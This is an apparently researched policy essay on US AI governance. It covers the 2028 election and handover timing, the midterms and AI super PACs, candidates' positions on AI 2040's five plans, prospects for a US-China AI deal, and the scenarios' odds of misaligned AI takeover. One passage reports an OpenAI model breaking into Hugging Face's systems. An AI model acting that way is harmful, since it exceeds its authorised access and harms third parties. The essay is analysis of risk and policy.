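The other reading is that the government acted quickly because it had no rules to follow. The left-leaning Center for American Progress and the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, in *What Should Be Done* (2026), both concluded that a supposedly voluntary programme had become a licensing system in practice. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it the worst version of a licensing system, because officials acted after the release and without agreed thresholds. Anthropic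 said OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws as Fable, but the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities. The government had been fighting Anthropic since February, when the Pentagon began trying to label the company a supply-chain risk, so outsiders couldn't easily tell whether it was acting for safety or out of revenge.

The administration finished the framework in early August but kept it secret. Publishing it would have helped. In October, Conner still couldn't establish which models it covered or whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). The Center for American Progress, where Conner works, warns that a president could secretly give his own party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other party.

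Both readings are fair, and which matters more depends on the plan. In an emergency like the one over Agent-4, an arbitrary order might be better than none. But Plan C+ works only if every American company slows down, and an order against one of them mostly helps its rivals. Under Plan A, Chinese officials would also have to believe that American rules would last, but Commerce dropped its June order after 18 days.

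A new president could send a similar letter on the first day in office. But the president would almost certainly need a law from Congress to hold all the companies to the same limit for years, despite lawsuits and a change of government.

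## Elections and the handover of January 2029

In *AI 2040*, the president elected in November 2028 chooses among the five plans in 2029. The election decides the path only if people are still doing most AI research when the new president takes office and the candidates offer different plans.

The electoral calendar is fixed. The Congress elected on 3 November 2026 will sit until 3 January 2029, when a new one meets. The presidential election is on 7 November 2028. Donald Trump can't run for a third term, so a new president will take office on 20 January 2029 whichever party wins.

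### Three dates for automated research

In *Research acceleration*, published in September 2026, OpenAI said it was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. If it meets that date, Trump will have about ten months left in office, and the parties will still be choosing their candidates. In *AI 2040*'s racing branch, superintelligence arrives roughly eight months after AI outperforms human researchers. The same gap, counted from March 2028, would put superintelligence around election day. OpenAI's automated researcher might be less capable than the one in the scenario, but if it isn't, Trump will make the main decisions.

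AI systems could also affect the election itself. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that superintelligence would be extremely effective in domestic politics, where nuclear weapons are of little use to a president.

Kokotajlo's median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028. The next president will have been elected by then but won't take office for another three weeks. Until then, only Trump could order a company to stop or offer China a deal. In *AI 2040*, research runs at 25 times today's speed once AI outperforms human researchers. At that rate, companies would do about 16 months' worth of today's research in those three weeks.

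The United States has been through a crisis during a handover before. In February 1933, with banks failing, President Hoover asked Franklin Roosevelt, who had beaten him in November, to promise publicly to balance the budget and protect the currency. Roosevelt declined. The panic grew until he took office in March and closed every bank in the country two days later. A constitutional amendment has since shortened the time between election and inauguration by about six weeks, but it still lasts more than ten weeks.

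In *AI 2040*'s default timeline, AI takes over coding in early 2030 and outperforms human researchers by the middle of that year. The new president would then have been in office for a year, with three years left and most senior officials in place. This is the only one of the three dates that would leave the choice to a new president who has had time to settle in. That president would still have to start early, because finding the world's chips takes most of 2029 under Plan A.

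The dates are uncertain and refer to slightly different milestones, but a difference of less than two years between forecasts is enough to change who makes the decision.

### What a successor can undo

A president who acted in 2028 would also want the policy to last. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful AI models to share safety test results with the government. Fortune (2024) reported during the next campaign that Trump wanted to "cancel" the order, and he revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The next president could revoke Trump's own order of June 2026 just as quickly.

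Controls on chip exports have lasted longer. The Biden administration introduced the main ones in 2022 and expanded them in September 2024. Trump has loosened them for some chips but kept the system, probably in part because both parties want to keep the American lead in AI. Chatham House's *Harris and Trump's shared goal masks a fundamental AI policy divide* (2024) predicted that this would be a central aim whoever won.

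Laws are harder to reverse. In 2025 Trump asked Congress to repeal the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises American chip factories, and Congress left it in place. His administration then used money from the act to take a stake in the chipmaker Intel, so even a law that survives may be used for a purpose Congress didn't plan. To pass in 2028, a law would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

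A later president could abandon an agreement with China, as Trump abandoned President Obama's 2015 nuclear deal with Iran in 2018. Obama had never submitted that deal to the Senate as a treaty. A treaty would be more secure, but the Senate might never approve it. The Council on Foreign Relations says the Treaty of Versailles, which President Wilson had negotiated himself, failed to win even a simple majority there.

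A treaty needs 67 Senate votes if every senator votes. An early count in Newsroom America's *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check* (2026) gave the Democrats 53 seats, including two independents, so they would need 14 Republican votes. Only about a third of the Senate is up for election in 2028, so voters have already chosen most of the senators whom a new president would ask to approve a treaty in 2029.

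A departing president can bind a successor more firmly by taking irreversible actions. *The 2028 Democratic Hopefuls on AI and Data Centers* (Beeton, 2026) cites reports that the Trump administration worked to transfer hundreds of thousands of advanced chips to suppliers of China's military. The next president can ban further sales but can't get those chips back. An attack on a Chinese datacentre would also be irreversible.

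Irreversible acts like these mostly commit a successor to racing or confrontation. Committing a successor to a slowdown is much harder, because a new president can let the companies start again. An outgoing president who favoured a slowdown could still make it easier for the successor to choose one, for instance by setting up a chip registry and testing verification devices.

### What the midterms showed

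The Democrats won the House and the Senate in November 2026. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) predicted that investigations in both chambers would hamper Trump's last two years.

A president doesn't have to change course after losing Congress, though. The Republicans lost both chambers in 2006, when the Iraq War was unpopular. President Bush replaced his defence secretary but announced in January 2007 that he was sending more troops to Iraq. The Congress elected in 2026 could likewise question AI companies and refuse to fund Trump's plans without getting him to slow anything down.

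AI mattered in the midterms, mostly because of datacentres. Voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 42 per cent of registered voters considered limiting datacentre construction very important or the most important issue (cited in Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Where the candidates stand on AI*). Chow (2026) concluded in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over datacentres helped the Democrats win.

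People can object to a datacentre because of their electricity bills and have no opinion about superintelligence, so this wasn't necessarily a vote to slow AI down. A president who won on anger about datacentres might also find Plan A awkward, because under it the world builds far more of them than it has now. The plan puts America's new datacentres in Mongolia, which might be its most popular part.

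Polls that ask about AI itself find worry in both parties.

| Poll, September 2026 | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too quickly (AP-NORC, 2,140 adults) | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| Safety matters more than innovation (*Trump and AI*, 1,007 likely voters) | 76% | 80% | 73% |

In the AP-NORC poll, only 8 per cent of adults thought AI was developing too slowly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). *Trump and AI* (2026) reports that 77 per cent of Republicans approved of Trump's performance as president but only 40 per cent approved of his handling of AI. In another poll, more than half of voters opposed companies building superintelligence (Mousicos 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*).

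In an essay on the "AI election", published the day after the midterms, Lehane of OpenAI cites his own polling, in which 66 per cent of voters supported continued AI development and 24 per cent favoured a pause. Most of the 66 per cent wanted stronger safeguards. He expects people to trust AI more as they use it more. OpenAI would benefit if candidates believed him, but his figures don't contradict the others. A voter who thinks AI is moving too fast and wants strict rules may still not want it to stop, and might be happy with Plan C+ or Plan A.

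Voters may also care about AI without voting on it. Herd (2026), in *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes*, argues that concern about AI could rise as suddenly as concern about COVID did in early 2020. A commenter on his essay replied that about half of voters see no difference between the parties on AI or don't care. On immigration, crime, abortion and the environment, only about 20 per cent prefer neither party. Labow's figures also show neither party with a clear lead on AI, with 23 per cent of adults trusting the Democrats more, 21 per cent trusting the Republicans more and 39 per cent trusting neither.

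AI could also dominate the election for reasons that have little to do with the five plans. In a scenario by New Consensus, the AI bubble collapses, banks fail and millions of people lose their jobs to AI. The fictional Kate Park wins the 2028 election during this crisis. A president elected this way would have a strong mandate to rebuild the economy, but not necessarily to let Chinese inspectors into American datacentres.

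### What the campaign money bought

AI companies and their backers tried to influence the midterms through super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in donations to such groups and to others that hide their donors. According to Stan, AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats.

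The money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

The networks' biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future, which favors light regulation, spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

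In South Carolina, Leading the Future backed the Republican Darline Graham for the Senate. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". In Colorado, Public First spent $600,000 against a Republican congressman who lost his seat, but a candidate it had supported in an Alabama primary lost.

White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by AI and cryptocurrency money had lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election. These losses are weak evidence of what voters think of AI companies, because more than $64 million of the money was cryptocurrency spending on one Senate race in Ohio. Republicans also did badly almost everywhere, so many of these candidates would probably have lost anyway.

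Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that the AI super PACs had already begun to change tactics because of a backlash in both parties. These super PACs may matter even less in a presidential race. Candidates and groups spent nearly $590 million on advertising for the Texas Senate seat alone, more than seven times what AI super PACs spent nationwide.

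### Whether candidates would offer five plans

In August, Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported that only one of nearly 20 possible Democratic candidates answered directly when asked about Senator Bernie Sanders's call for AI companies to "stop building machines that humans cannot control". None endorsed the idea, and almost none criticised it. Rahm Emanuel, a former mayor of Chicago, came closest to criticising it, saying "A pause is fine — but then what?" before discussing energy.

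Candidates became bolder in September, after the heads of the AI companies called for a slowdown. Trump called the warnings a "HOAX" and said he was the only guardrail AI needed, according to Colvin (2026), in *Potential Democratic candidates race to respond to AI threat amid Trump's dismissals*. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia told a rally that a capable president would "rush inspectors into frontier labs" and "lead the world toward an AI treaty". He later kept his seat in a state that Trump had won, so talking about a treaty evidently didn't lose him the election.

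The table compares five possible candidates with the plans in *AI 2040*. Some of the details about Rubio and Ocasio-Cortez come from the comments under Herd's essay.

| Possible candidate | Position by December 2026 | Closest plan | Why the match is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| JD Vance (R) | Opposes heavy regulation; said executives' calls for it felt like a "Trojan horse" | D | He also distrusts powerful technology companies |
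| Marco Rubio (R) | Has said little about AI; has long favoured pressure on China | Perhaps a mild Plan B | Export controls are much less drastic than sabotage |
| Gavin Newsom (D) | Signed California's SB 53; ordered faster work on independent oversight and "kill switches" | C+ | These rules don't require companies to slow down |
| Jon Ossoff (D) | Wants inspectors, a federal law and an AI treaty | A | A treaty could cover weapons or terrorism and leave the race alone |
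| Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (D) | Leads a House bill to stop datacentre construction | S | She has called AI a bubble |

Vance offers voters the clearest choice on AI. Stokel-Walker describes his views as remarkably consistent since February 2025, when he warned European leaders against burdensome rules. But Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, told Axios that Democrats should worry that Vance could become the first major candidate after Ocasio-Cortez to support a pause on datacentres. Carlson's concern suggests that the parties' positions aren't settled.

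Ocasio-Cortez's position shows why a candidate's reasons matter as well as her policies. By one commenter's summary, her bill would ban new datacentres until the United States had passed a long list of protections, and ban AI chip exports until other countries had met the same list. That could slow AI more than anything else in the table, but a president who thinks AI is a bubble might let building resume once the American protections were in place, however capable AI had become.

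A governor who removes tax breaks for datacentres can sound tough on AI without deciding whether to slow research or negotiate with China. Lehane proposes a "third path" between letting AI advance without speed limits and leaving control to a "self-appointed elite". Nearly every candidate could accept this, and it is compatible with any policy from Plan D with some testing to Plan A.

Herd expects both nominees to sound cautious about AI by the autumn of 2028, whatever they believe. He therefore thinks voters will make the real choice in the primaries, and that people who worry about AI should spend 2027 finding or persuading candidates. His critic in the comments doubts that AI will decide many primary votes, and thinks party leaders may settle the Democratic nomination among themselves. Either way, candidates have to hire advisers in 2027, and those advisers may matter more in January 2029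 than the candidates' speeches.

A vague campaign can still lead to drastic change. Lehane compares 2028 with 1932, when Roosevelt won and went on to create the New Deal. His party had campaigned on cutting federal spending by a quarter, so few voters could have foreseen the New Deal. If 2028 resembles 1932, voters will choose who sets AI policy without knowing what that policy will be.

Three questions would distinguish the candidates better than asking whether they take AI safety seriously. Would they make American companies slow down before China agreed to do the same? Would they let Chinese inspectors into American datacentres? If both countries stopped AI research, what would have to happen before it restarted? A supporter of Plan D would say no to the first two, while a supporter of Plan C+ would say yes to the first. Only someone open to Plan A or Plan S could say yes to the second,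 and their answer to the third would show which of those two plans they preferred.

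## Whether China would agree and a deal would last

A president who chose Plan A or Plan S would need China to agree to a deal and keep to it for ten years or more. The scenarios differ on how likely that is, partly because they rest on different assumptions about what Chinese leaders want.

### What the scenarios assume about Beijing

In *AI 2027*, China steals AI technology and races the United States, but it also asks for a deal, which the US president rejects in the race ending. In *AI 2040*, Chinese leaders want a similar deal and get it because a different US president proposes it.

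In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives the AI Futures Project's two reasons for expecting China to accept a deal. The first is that China's leaders have the same worries as American ones, including social disruption and the risk of extinction. The second is that China is losing the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement for it. The second reason could hold even if the first is wrong, because a government that thought AI was perfectly safe would still want a stronger rival to stop.

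Anthropic's paper on 2028 treats China as a competitor for America to outpace. Its evidence is smuggled chips and copied models, which help explain how Chinese companies keep up but are little guide to what agreements their government would sign. The Soviet Union, for example, stole secrets from the American atomic bomb project and later agreed to limit nuclear weapons.

Some evidence suggests that the two governments don't share fears about AI. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* observes that leading Chinese developers care less than American ones about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. China treats AI as a means rather than an end, and Xi Jinping talks about winning advantages in AI rather than winning a race. Leaders who think this way would see less danger in racing and have less to gain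 from stopping.

A narrower fear that the US and China share is easier to find. In Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, Patricia Kim argues that both countries face a growing threat from terrorists and rogue states that use AI. That threat is a good reason to exchange warnings, but not necessarily to slow AI development.

Chinese leaders may also doubt that they are losing. In the same collection, Ryan Hass expects the two countries to develop AI side by side, with neither gaining a decisive edge. He notes that the performance gap between their best models shrank from 9.3 per cent in 2024 to 1.7 per cent by February 2025. The gap in chips looks wider. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November 2026 that China was "probably many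 years behind". But Bessent was defending American policy, and a deal depends on what Xi's advisers believe.

### The summits of 2026

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. *AI Race May Be on the Docket for Trump’s Meeting With Xi* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that before the first meeting, both governments were considering official talks on AI, which would be the first of Trump's second term. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the meeting mattered for a shared understanding of "bottom lines" and continued dialogue rather than for immediate breakthroughs.

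On 14 September, two days after the heads of the American AI companies called for a slowdown, the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, published *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). According to the full headline, readers shouldn't rule out the two leaders doing so either.

At the White House ten days later, Xi urged safeguards to keep AI under human control and Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two leaders agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI by November. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs from the summit, though the two sides also promised to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces.

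In a speech on 10 November, covered in *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said the two countries would use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command of them. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. Outsiders couldn't tell whether Washington would have to report it if an American model broke into a Chinese company's systems, as OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face's.

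In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI, while Xi asked for coordination on its security risks, according to *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (EconoTimes, 2026). The next day, Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. The Chinese state news agency's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), includes Xi's remark that AI must stay under human control but does not mention an agreement on military decisions. Neither side has explained how the agreement would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

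The announcement builds on a promise President Biden and Xi made in November 2024 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. David Edelman, another contributor to the Brookings collection, credits unofficial talks with keeping that idea alive when official contact had almost stopped. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, has held 14 rounds of such talks on AI with Brookings since 2019.

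Both pledges restrict how armed forces use AI, but neither includes the limits on AI capabilities that Plans A and S would require. In early December the Atlantic Council's headline still looked right, since the two governments were talking more but not slowing AI development. Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami later that month.

Xi's speeches fit the AI Futures Project's picture of a China that would agree to a deal. But they are weak evidence that he fears AI, because a country that is behind has a reason to ask for limits whether or not its leader fears the technology.

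### What each side could get without a deal

A government's readiness to sign depends on what it expects to happen if nobody signs. *Superpowers and AGI*, from the Washington think tank CNAS, provides a framework for how the US or China might gain or lose power and influence as AGI develops. The scenarios describe at least two ways this could happen. In *AI 2027*, power comes mostly from having the most capable model. In Anthropic's worse scenario for 2028, China gains power by putting slightly weaker models to use faster.

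The second possibility could make Washington wary of a deal. If both countries stopped training new models but kept using old ones, the country better at putting AI to work would gain. American officials might fear that a pause would remove America's main advantage and leave China's intact.

An example shows why Marsh is unsure whether a bigger American lead would make a deal more likely. Suppose the future is worth 100 points to the two countries together if people keep control of AI, and nothing to either if they lose it. A deal leaves a 10 per cent risk of losing control, so it is worth 90 points in total. If there is no deal, each country's fallback is the number of points it expects to get by racing.

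| If the countries race | US fallback | China's fallback | Gained by making a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small US lead: 40% risk of losing control, and the US expects 60% of what remains | 36 | 24 | 30 |
| Large US lead: the same risk, and the US expects 80% | 48 | 12 | 30 |
| Large US lead that also makes racing safer: 20% risk, and the US expects 80% | 64 | 16 | 10 |

If the US lead is small, an even split gives each side 45 points, and both should accept it. If the lead is large, China has more reason to make a deal because it expects only 12 points without one. But the United States expects 48 points from racing, so it would refuse an even split and hold out for better terms.

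If the two countries split the 90 points 35 to 20, as Plan A splits their compute, America would get about 57 and China 33. Both would accept this split whether the lead was small or large. But if the lead also made racing safer, America would expect 64 points without a deal, so it would reject the deal. Marsh likewise warns that reducing the risk of a race can leave less room for an agreement.

In this invented example, the gains from a deal also depend on how much the governments fear racing. If both thought racing was no riskier than a deal, their fallbacks would add up to the full 90 points and neither could gain without the other losing. Trump's position in 2026 was close to this. He wanted to preserve American leadership, and Bessent called that lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. A president with the same lead who took the risk of losing control of AI more seriously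 could still want to negotiate.

Marsh suggests starting with a deal that sets no limits, under which the two countries would share information about their AI progress and check each other's large datacentres. This would give each a better idea of its fallback if later talks failed, and make a later agreement easier to verify. Exchanging testing methods, as Bessent proposed, is a much smaller step.

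### Why arms agreements last or fail

The AI Futures Project itself estimates a roughly 48 per cent chance that Plan A's deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years, according to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. If that risk were spread evenly, it would be about 6 per cent a year, and a deal signed in 2029 would have about a two-in-three chance of reaching 2035, when AI in the scenario matches the best human experts.

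Alexander takes his precedents from nuclear weapons. START, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, and its successor New START limited the two largest nuclear arsenals for most of the period from 1994 to 2026. The treaties set equal limits on arsenals that were roughly equal, so neither country had to give up a lead. Inspectors could visit each side's bases, and warheads changed slowly enough for the limits to stay relevant. The US Senate approved both treaties.

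New START broke down over Russia's invasion of Ukraine, not a dispute about counting warheads. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran lasted little more than two years after it took effect. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the deal's main limits, but Trump thought it was a bad deal and withdrew in 2018. Iran had shipped away most of its enriched uranium and removed thousands of centrifuges in return for relief from sanctions, which an American president could restore with a signature. About a year after Trump withdrew, Iran began to exceed the limits.

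Like START, Plan A asks both countries to accept the same kind of restriction and inspection. But without Senate approval, it would be as easy to abandon as the Iran deal. Inspection problems didn't cause either agreement to fail, so better verification wouldn't have saved them. This supports Friedman's objection that verification doesn't give either country a reason to stay in the agreement as power shifts.

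Power could shift much faster under Plan A than it did between nuclear rivals. In Alexander's example, the American economy grows by 150 per cent a year and China's by 100 per cent. After ten years, America's economy would have grown about nine times as much as China's, and the United States could easily overpower China. Plan A deals with this by confining the fastest AI-driven growth to special zones that all the countries monitor, so they would have to keep agreeing on economic growth as well as on AI.

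The United States and China would also have to settle disputes about which AI research is safe. In one dispute in the scenario, the American president telephones Xi, they threaten and yell at each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if America adopts it too. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the "deal" is only a way of sharing information, and that the leaders settle the rest by pressuring each other.

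Relations in 2026 depended on the two leaders in a similar way. Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump leaves office in January 2029, just as Plan A would begin. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told ABC News that the working groups and military contacts agreed in September suggested an effort to make stability more durable. But the same summit extended the two countries' trade truce by only two months.

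Chinese strategists may not find the Cold War an encouraging example. In Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*, an American columnist recalls telling a counterpart in Beijing that Washington and Moscow had gradually learned to coordinate on nuclear weapons. The counterpart replied that this "did not end well for the Soviet Union."

### Taiwan, Washington and Canada

A conflict over Taiwan could undermine an AI agreement, as the war in Ukraine undermined New START. Taiwan also makes most of the world's advanced chips, so under Plan A it would have to admit American and Chinese auditors to its factories. Alexander expects little difficulty, because he thinks the other chipmaking countries are "client states kept on very short leashes". He seems to underestimate the problem, since Beijing claims Taiwan as its own territory and many Taiwanese would probably see Chinese inspectors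 as a step towards Chinese rule.

Beijing might also ask for concessions on Taiwan in return for a deal. In May, Trump discussed American arms sales to the island with Xi, despite a longstanding US assurance that Washington wouldn't do so, and said he was holding a $14 billion package "in abeyance", according to Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026). A later president could give up such sales in exchange for limits on AI, but would probably lose votes in the Senate by doing so. Supporters of an agreement can reply that an AI race endangers Taiwan too. In *AI 2027*, both countries move forces around the island after China steals Agent-2, an American AI model.

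Other critics think *AI 2040* underestimates American hostility to China. Mowshowitz cites one, Poplicola, who says the scenario doesn't take seriously that many Americans see foreign authoritarianism as the real existential threat. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces part of this attitude to technology leaders, investors and foundations that appear to have influenced the Biden administration. The attitude outlasted that administration, and on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas datacentres. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) reported that analysts warned these curbs and changing politics in Washington could strain relations again.

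Mowshowitz replies that people who think America or China would never agree should look for an alternative. He adds that the US government's response to Mythos would have sounded fantastical a few months earlier. Politics can change that fast, but the response to Mythos isn't an encouraging example for a treaty, because one of the government's first forceful acts was to stop foreigners from using Anthropic's models. Another frightening model could just as easily lead to a demand to shut China out as to an agreement with it.

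Hass thinks Trump is unusually free to change American attitudes because he doesn't worry about looking weak on China. The president who takes office in 2029 may not have that freedom.

Third countries could also object. Kyle Corbitt doubts that Canadian voters would accept thousands of Chinese datacentres. His doubt is reasonable, especially since Beijing interfered in Canada's 2019 and 2021 elections, according to Diana Fu in the Brookings collection. Mowshowitz doesn't think this part of the plan is especially hard, provided the economics work out. Canada could probably make a lot of money from the datacentres, but it would also have to agree to help seize them if the deal collapsed, which could put it in the middle of a war between the US and China.

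If Canada refused, the two governments could look for another host or keep the datacentres in their own countries, where inspectors could still check them. But with its datacentres in China, the Chinese government could keep its chips if it left the agreement, and the United States would have to attack Chinese territory to stop it from using them.

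## How much weight the scenarios' odds and dates can bear

*AI 2040* comes with a set of odds, which Lifland compiled for a supplement called "Comparing Possible Plans" and Hamamoto reproduces. Five of the six authors estimated how likely the United States is to follow each plan. Lifland alone then estimated how each plan would turn out if somebody attempted it from early 2029.

| Plan | Chance that it happens | Chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover | Chance of a great future |
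|---|---|---|---|
| A, verified slowdown | 3–15% | 72% | 42% |
| B, confront China | 8–15% | 50% | 25% |
| C+, domestic regulation | 8–25% | 45% | 25% |
| C, burn the lead | 10–20% | 40% | 20% |
| D, full-speed race | 25–50% | 25% | 10% |

Plan S has no row because the authors counted it under "other". All five think Plan D is the most likely path. Larsen gives it 50 per cent, Kokotajlo and Dean 30 each, Greenblatt 28 and Lifland 25.

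The last column is lower than the one before it because people could, for example, keep control of AI and still end up under a dictator. By Lifland's figures, about 58 per cent of the futures that avoid a takeover are great under Plan A, compared with 40 per cent under Plan D. Most of Plan A's advantage therefore comes from its lower risk of takeover.

Lifland doesn't trust the exact numbers, but he is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B, C and D.

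At the end of July, less than three weeks after *AI 2040* came out, Rodriguez and Cox reported a higher range for the chance of Plan A, 5 to 20 per cent. They don't explain the change, but it may come from the wording, because their range covers "Plan A (or something like it)", which includes more futures.

Kokotajlo told them that even Plan A carries roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe. In the supplement, the authors' individual estimates of the risk of a misaligned takeover under Plan A range from 19 to 30 per cent. Kokotajlo may not count every takeover as a total catastrophe, but the mismatch is a good reason not to read much into differences of five or ten points.

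### Averaging over the plans

Nobody knows which plan a president will follow, so the overall chance of avoiding a takeover is an average across the plans, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose someone gives Plan A 10 per cent, Plan B 10, Plans C+ and C 15 each, and Plan D 40. These weights are only illustrative, but they all fall within the authors' ranges. The remaining 10 per cent covers Plan S and anything else, and it stays out of the sum because Lifland's table has no outcome for it. The average is then:

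(10 × 72 + 10 × 50 + 15 × 45 + 15 × 40 + 40 × 25) ÷ 90 ≈ 39 per cent

Doubling the chance of Plan A by moving ten percentage points to it from Plan D would be a remarkable political success for campaigners. It would raise the average by about 5 points, to 44 per cent.

Changing one estimate makes a bigger difference than doubling the plan's chances. Kokotajlo and Greenblatt, who both helped write the plan, disagree about the risks of racing. In their individual views of Plan D, Kokotajlo put the chance of avoiding a takeover at 10 per cent and Greenblatt put it at 55. Replacing Lifland's 25 with Greenblatt's figure raises the average by about 13 points, to 52 per cent. Using Kokotajlo's figure instead lowers it to 32.

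The authors gave their individual figures under looser assumptions than Lifland used for his table, so some of the 13 points may come from different definitions.

The choice of plan still matters a great deal to someone who can make it. On Lifland's figures, a president who picks Plan A over Plan D raises the chance of avoiding a takeover by 47 points, to 72 per cent. If Plan D's chance is really 55 per cent and Plan A's is unchanged, the gain is only 17 points, in exchange for a decade of inspections and lost profits. But every author gives Plan A better odds than Plan D. The lowest individual figure for Plan A, 70 per cent, is 15 points above the highest for Plan D.

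They disagree just as much about Plan C. Larsen and Kokotajlo put the risk of a misaligned takeover at roughly 70 per cent, Lifland and Dean at about half, Halstead at about a third and Greenblatt at about 20 per cent. Greenblatt's estimate for Plan C, in which the leading company pauses for a few months, is lower than Lifland's for a six-year international slowdown.

Much of this probably depends on how long it takes to align a superintelligence. Kokotajlo expects that developers will have to stop several times along the way, sometimes to restart training with a different design, and that these delays will total far more than a few months. He isn't sure that a decade would be enough if only humans did the research. Someone who expects today's methods to work with modest fixes will give Plans C and D much better odds and see less need for Plan A.

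Estimates also change with how a plan is defined. Greenblatt (2025) put the risk of AI takeover at 7 per cent under his own, similar Plan A, while the most optimistic figure in the supplement is 19 per cent.

More estimates from people who didn't write the plans would help. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, gave one in November. According to EconoTimes' *Christiano Puts Three-Year AI Takeover Odds Near 50%* (2026), he put the chance of a takeover near 50 per cent over three years if AI companies fail to take proactive steps, and at 10 per cent within one year. His estimate is close to Greenblatt's view of Plan D, though it covers a fixed period and the plans don't. It gives some support to the plans' view of how large the danger is, but it isn't evidence that Plan A would reduce that danger.

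### How AI 2027's predictions turned out

Nobody can yet check the odds of a takeover against events, but *AI 2027* also made many predictions about 2025 and 2026. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, graded those for 2025 in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). They compared the pace of AI progress with the scenario's, so a measure that rose half as far as predicted counted as moving at half the pace. Overall, they found that AI had progressed at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace.

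| Prediction for 2025 | Result |
|---|---|
| The best model scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, by the middle of the year | 74.5% |
| The leading company earns $18 billion a year | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| The leading company is worth $500 billion by June | OpenAI was worth that much in October |
| The leading company is three to nine months ahead of its American rivals | At most about two months |
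| AI agents impress in demonstrations but are unreliable, and few people use them as personal assistants | Broadly right |

The coding test prediction was the clearest miss. The best score at the time was 72 per cent, so models achieved only about a fifth of the expected improvement. Revenue grew slightly faster than in the story.

The graders got the 65 per cent by averaging over categories of prediction. Averaging over the 15 individual predictions gives 75 per cent, but seven of those were about compute, which the authors think is a less direct sign of what AI can do. The length of coding task that models could complete has two grades. It grew at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the project's forecasting model, but at only 0.66 times the pace on the graph the project had published, which contained an error.

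In August, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead raised the overall grade to between 70 and 90 per cent in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). AI progress may well have sped up, but they also dropped some old predictions from the calculation, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025, where progress had been slowest. The rise in the grade therefore doesn't show by itself how much AI progress sped up.

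The same update lists some misses that are harder to express as a speed. *AI 2027* predicted that China would bring its AI companies together under state direction in mid-2026, but as far as the authors could tell, this hadn't happened. The public also paid less attention to AI than they had predicted, at least according to the survey they had chosen to track it, and they call this their biggest error. Their prediction that Chinese models would be six months behind the best American ones was about right.

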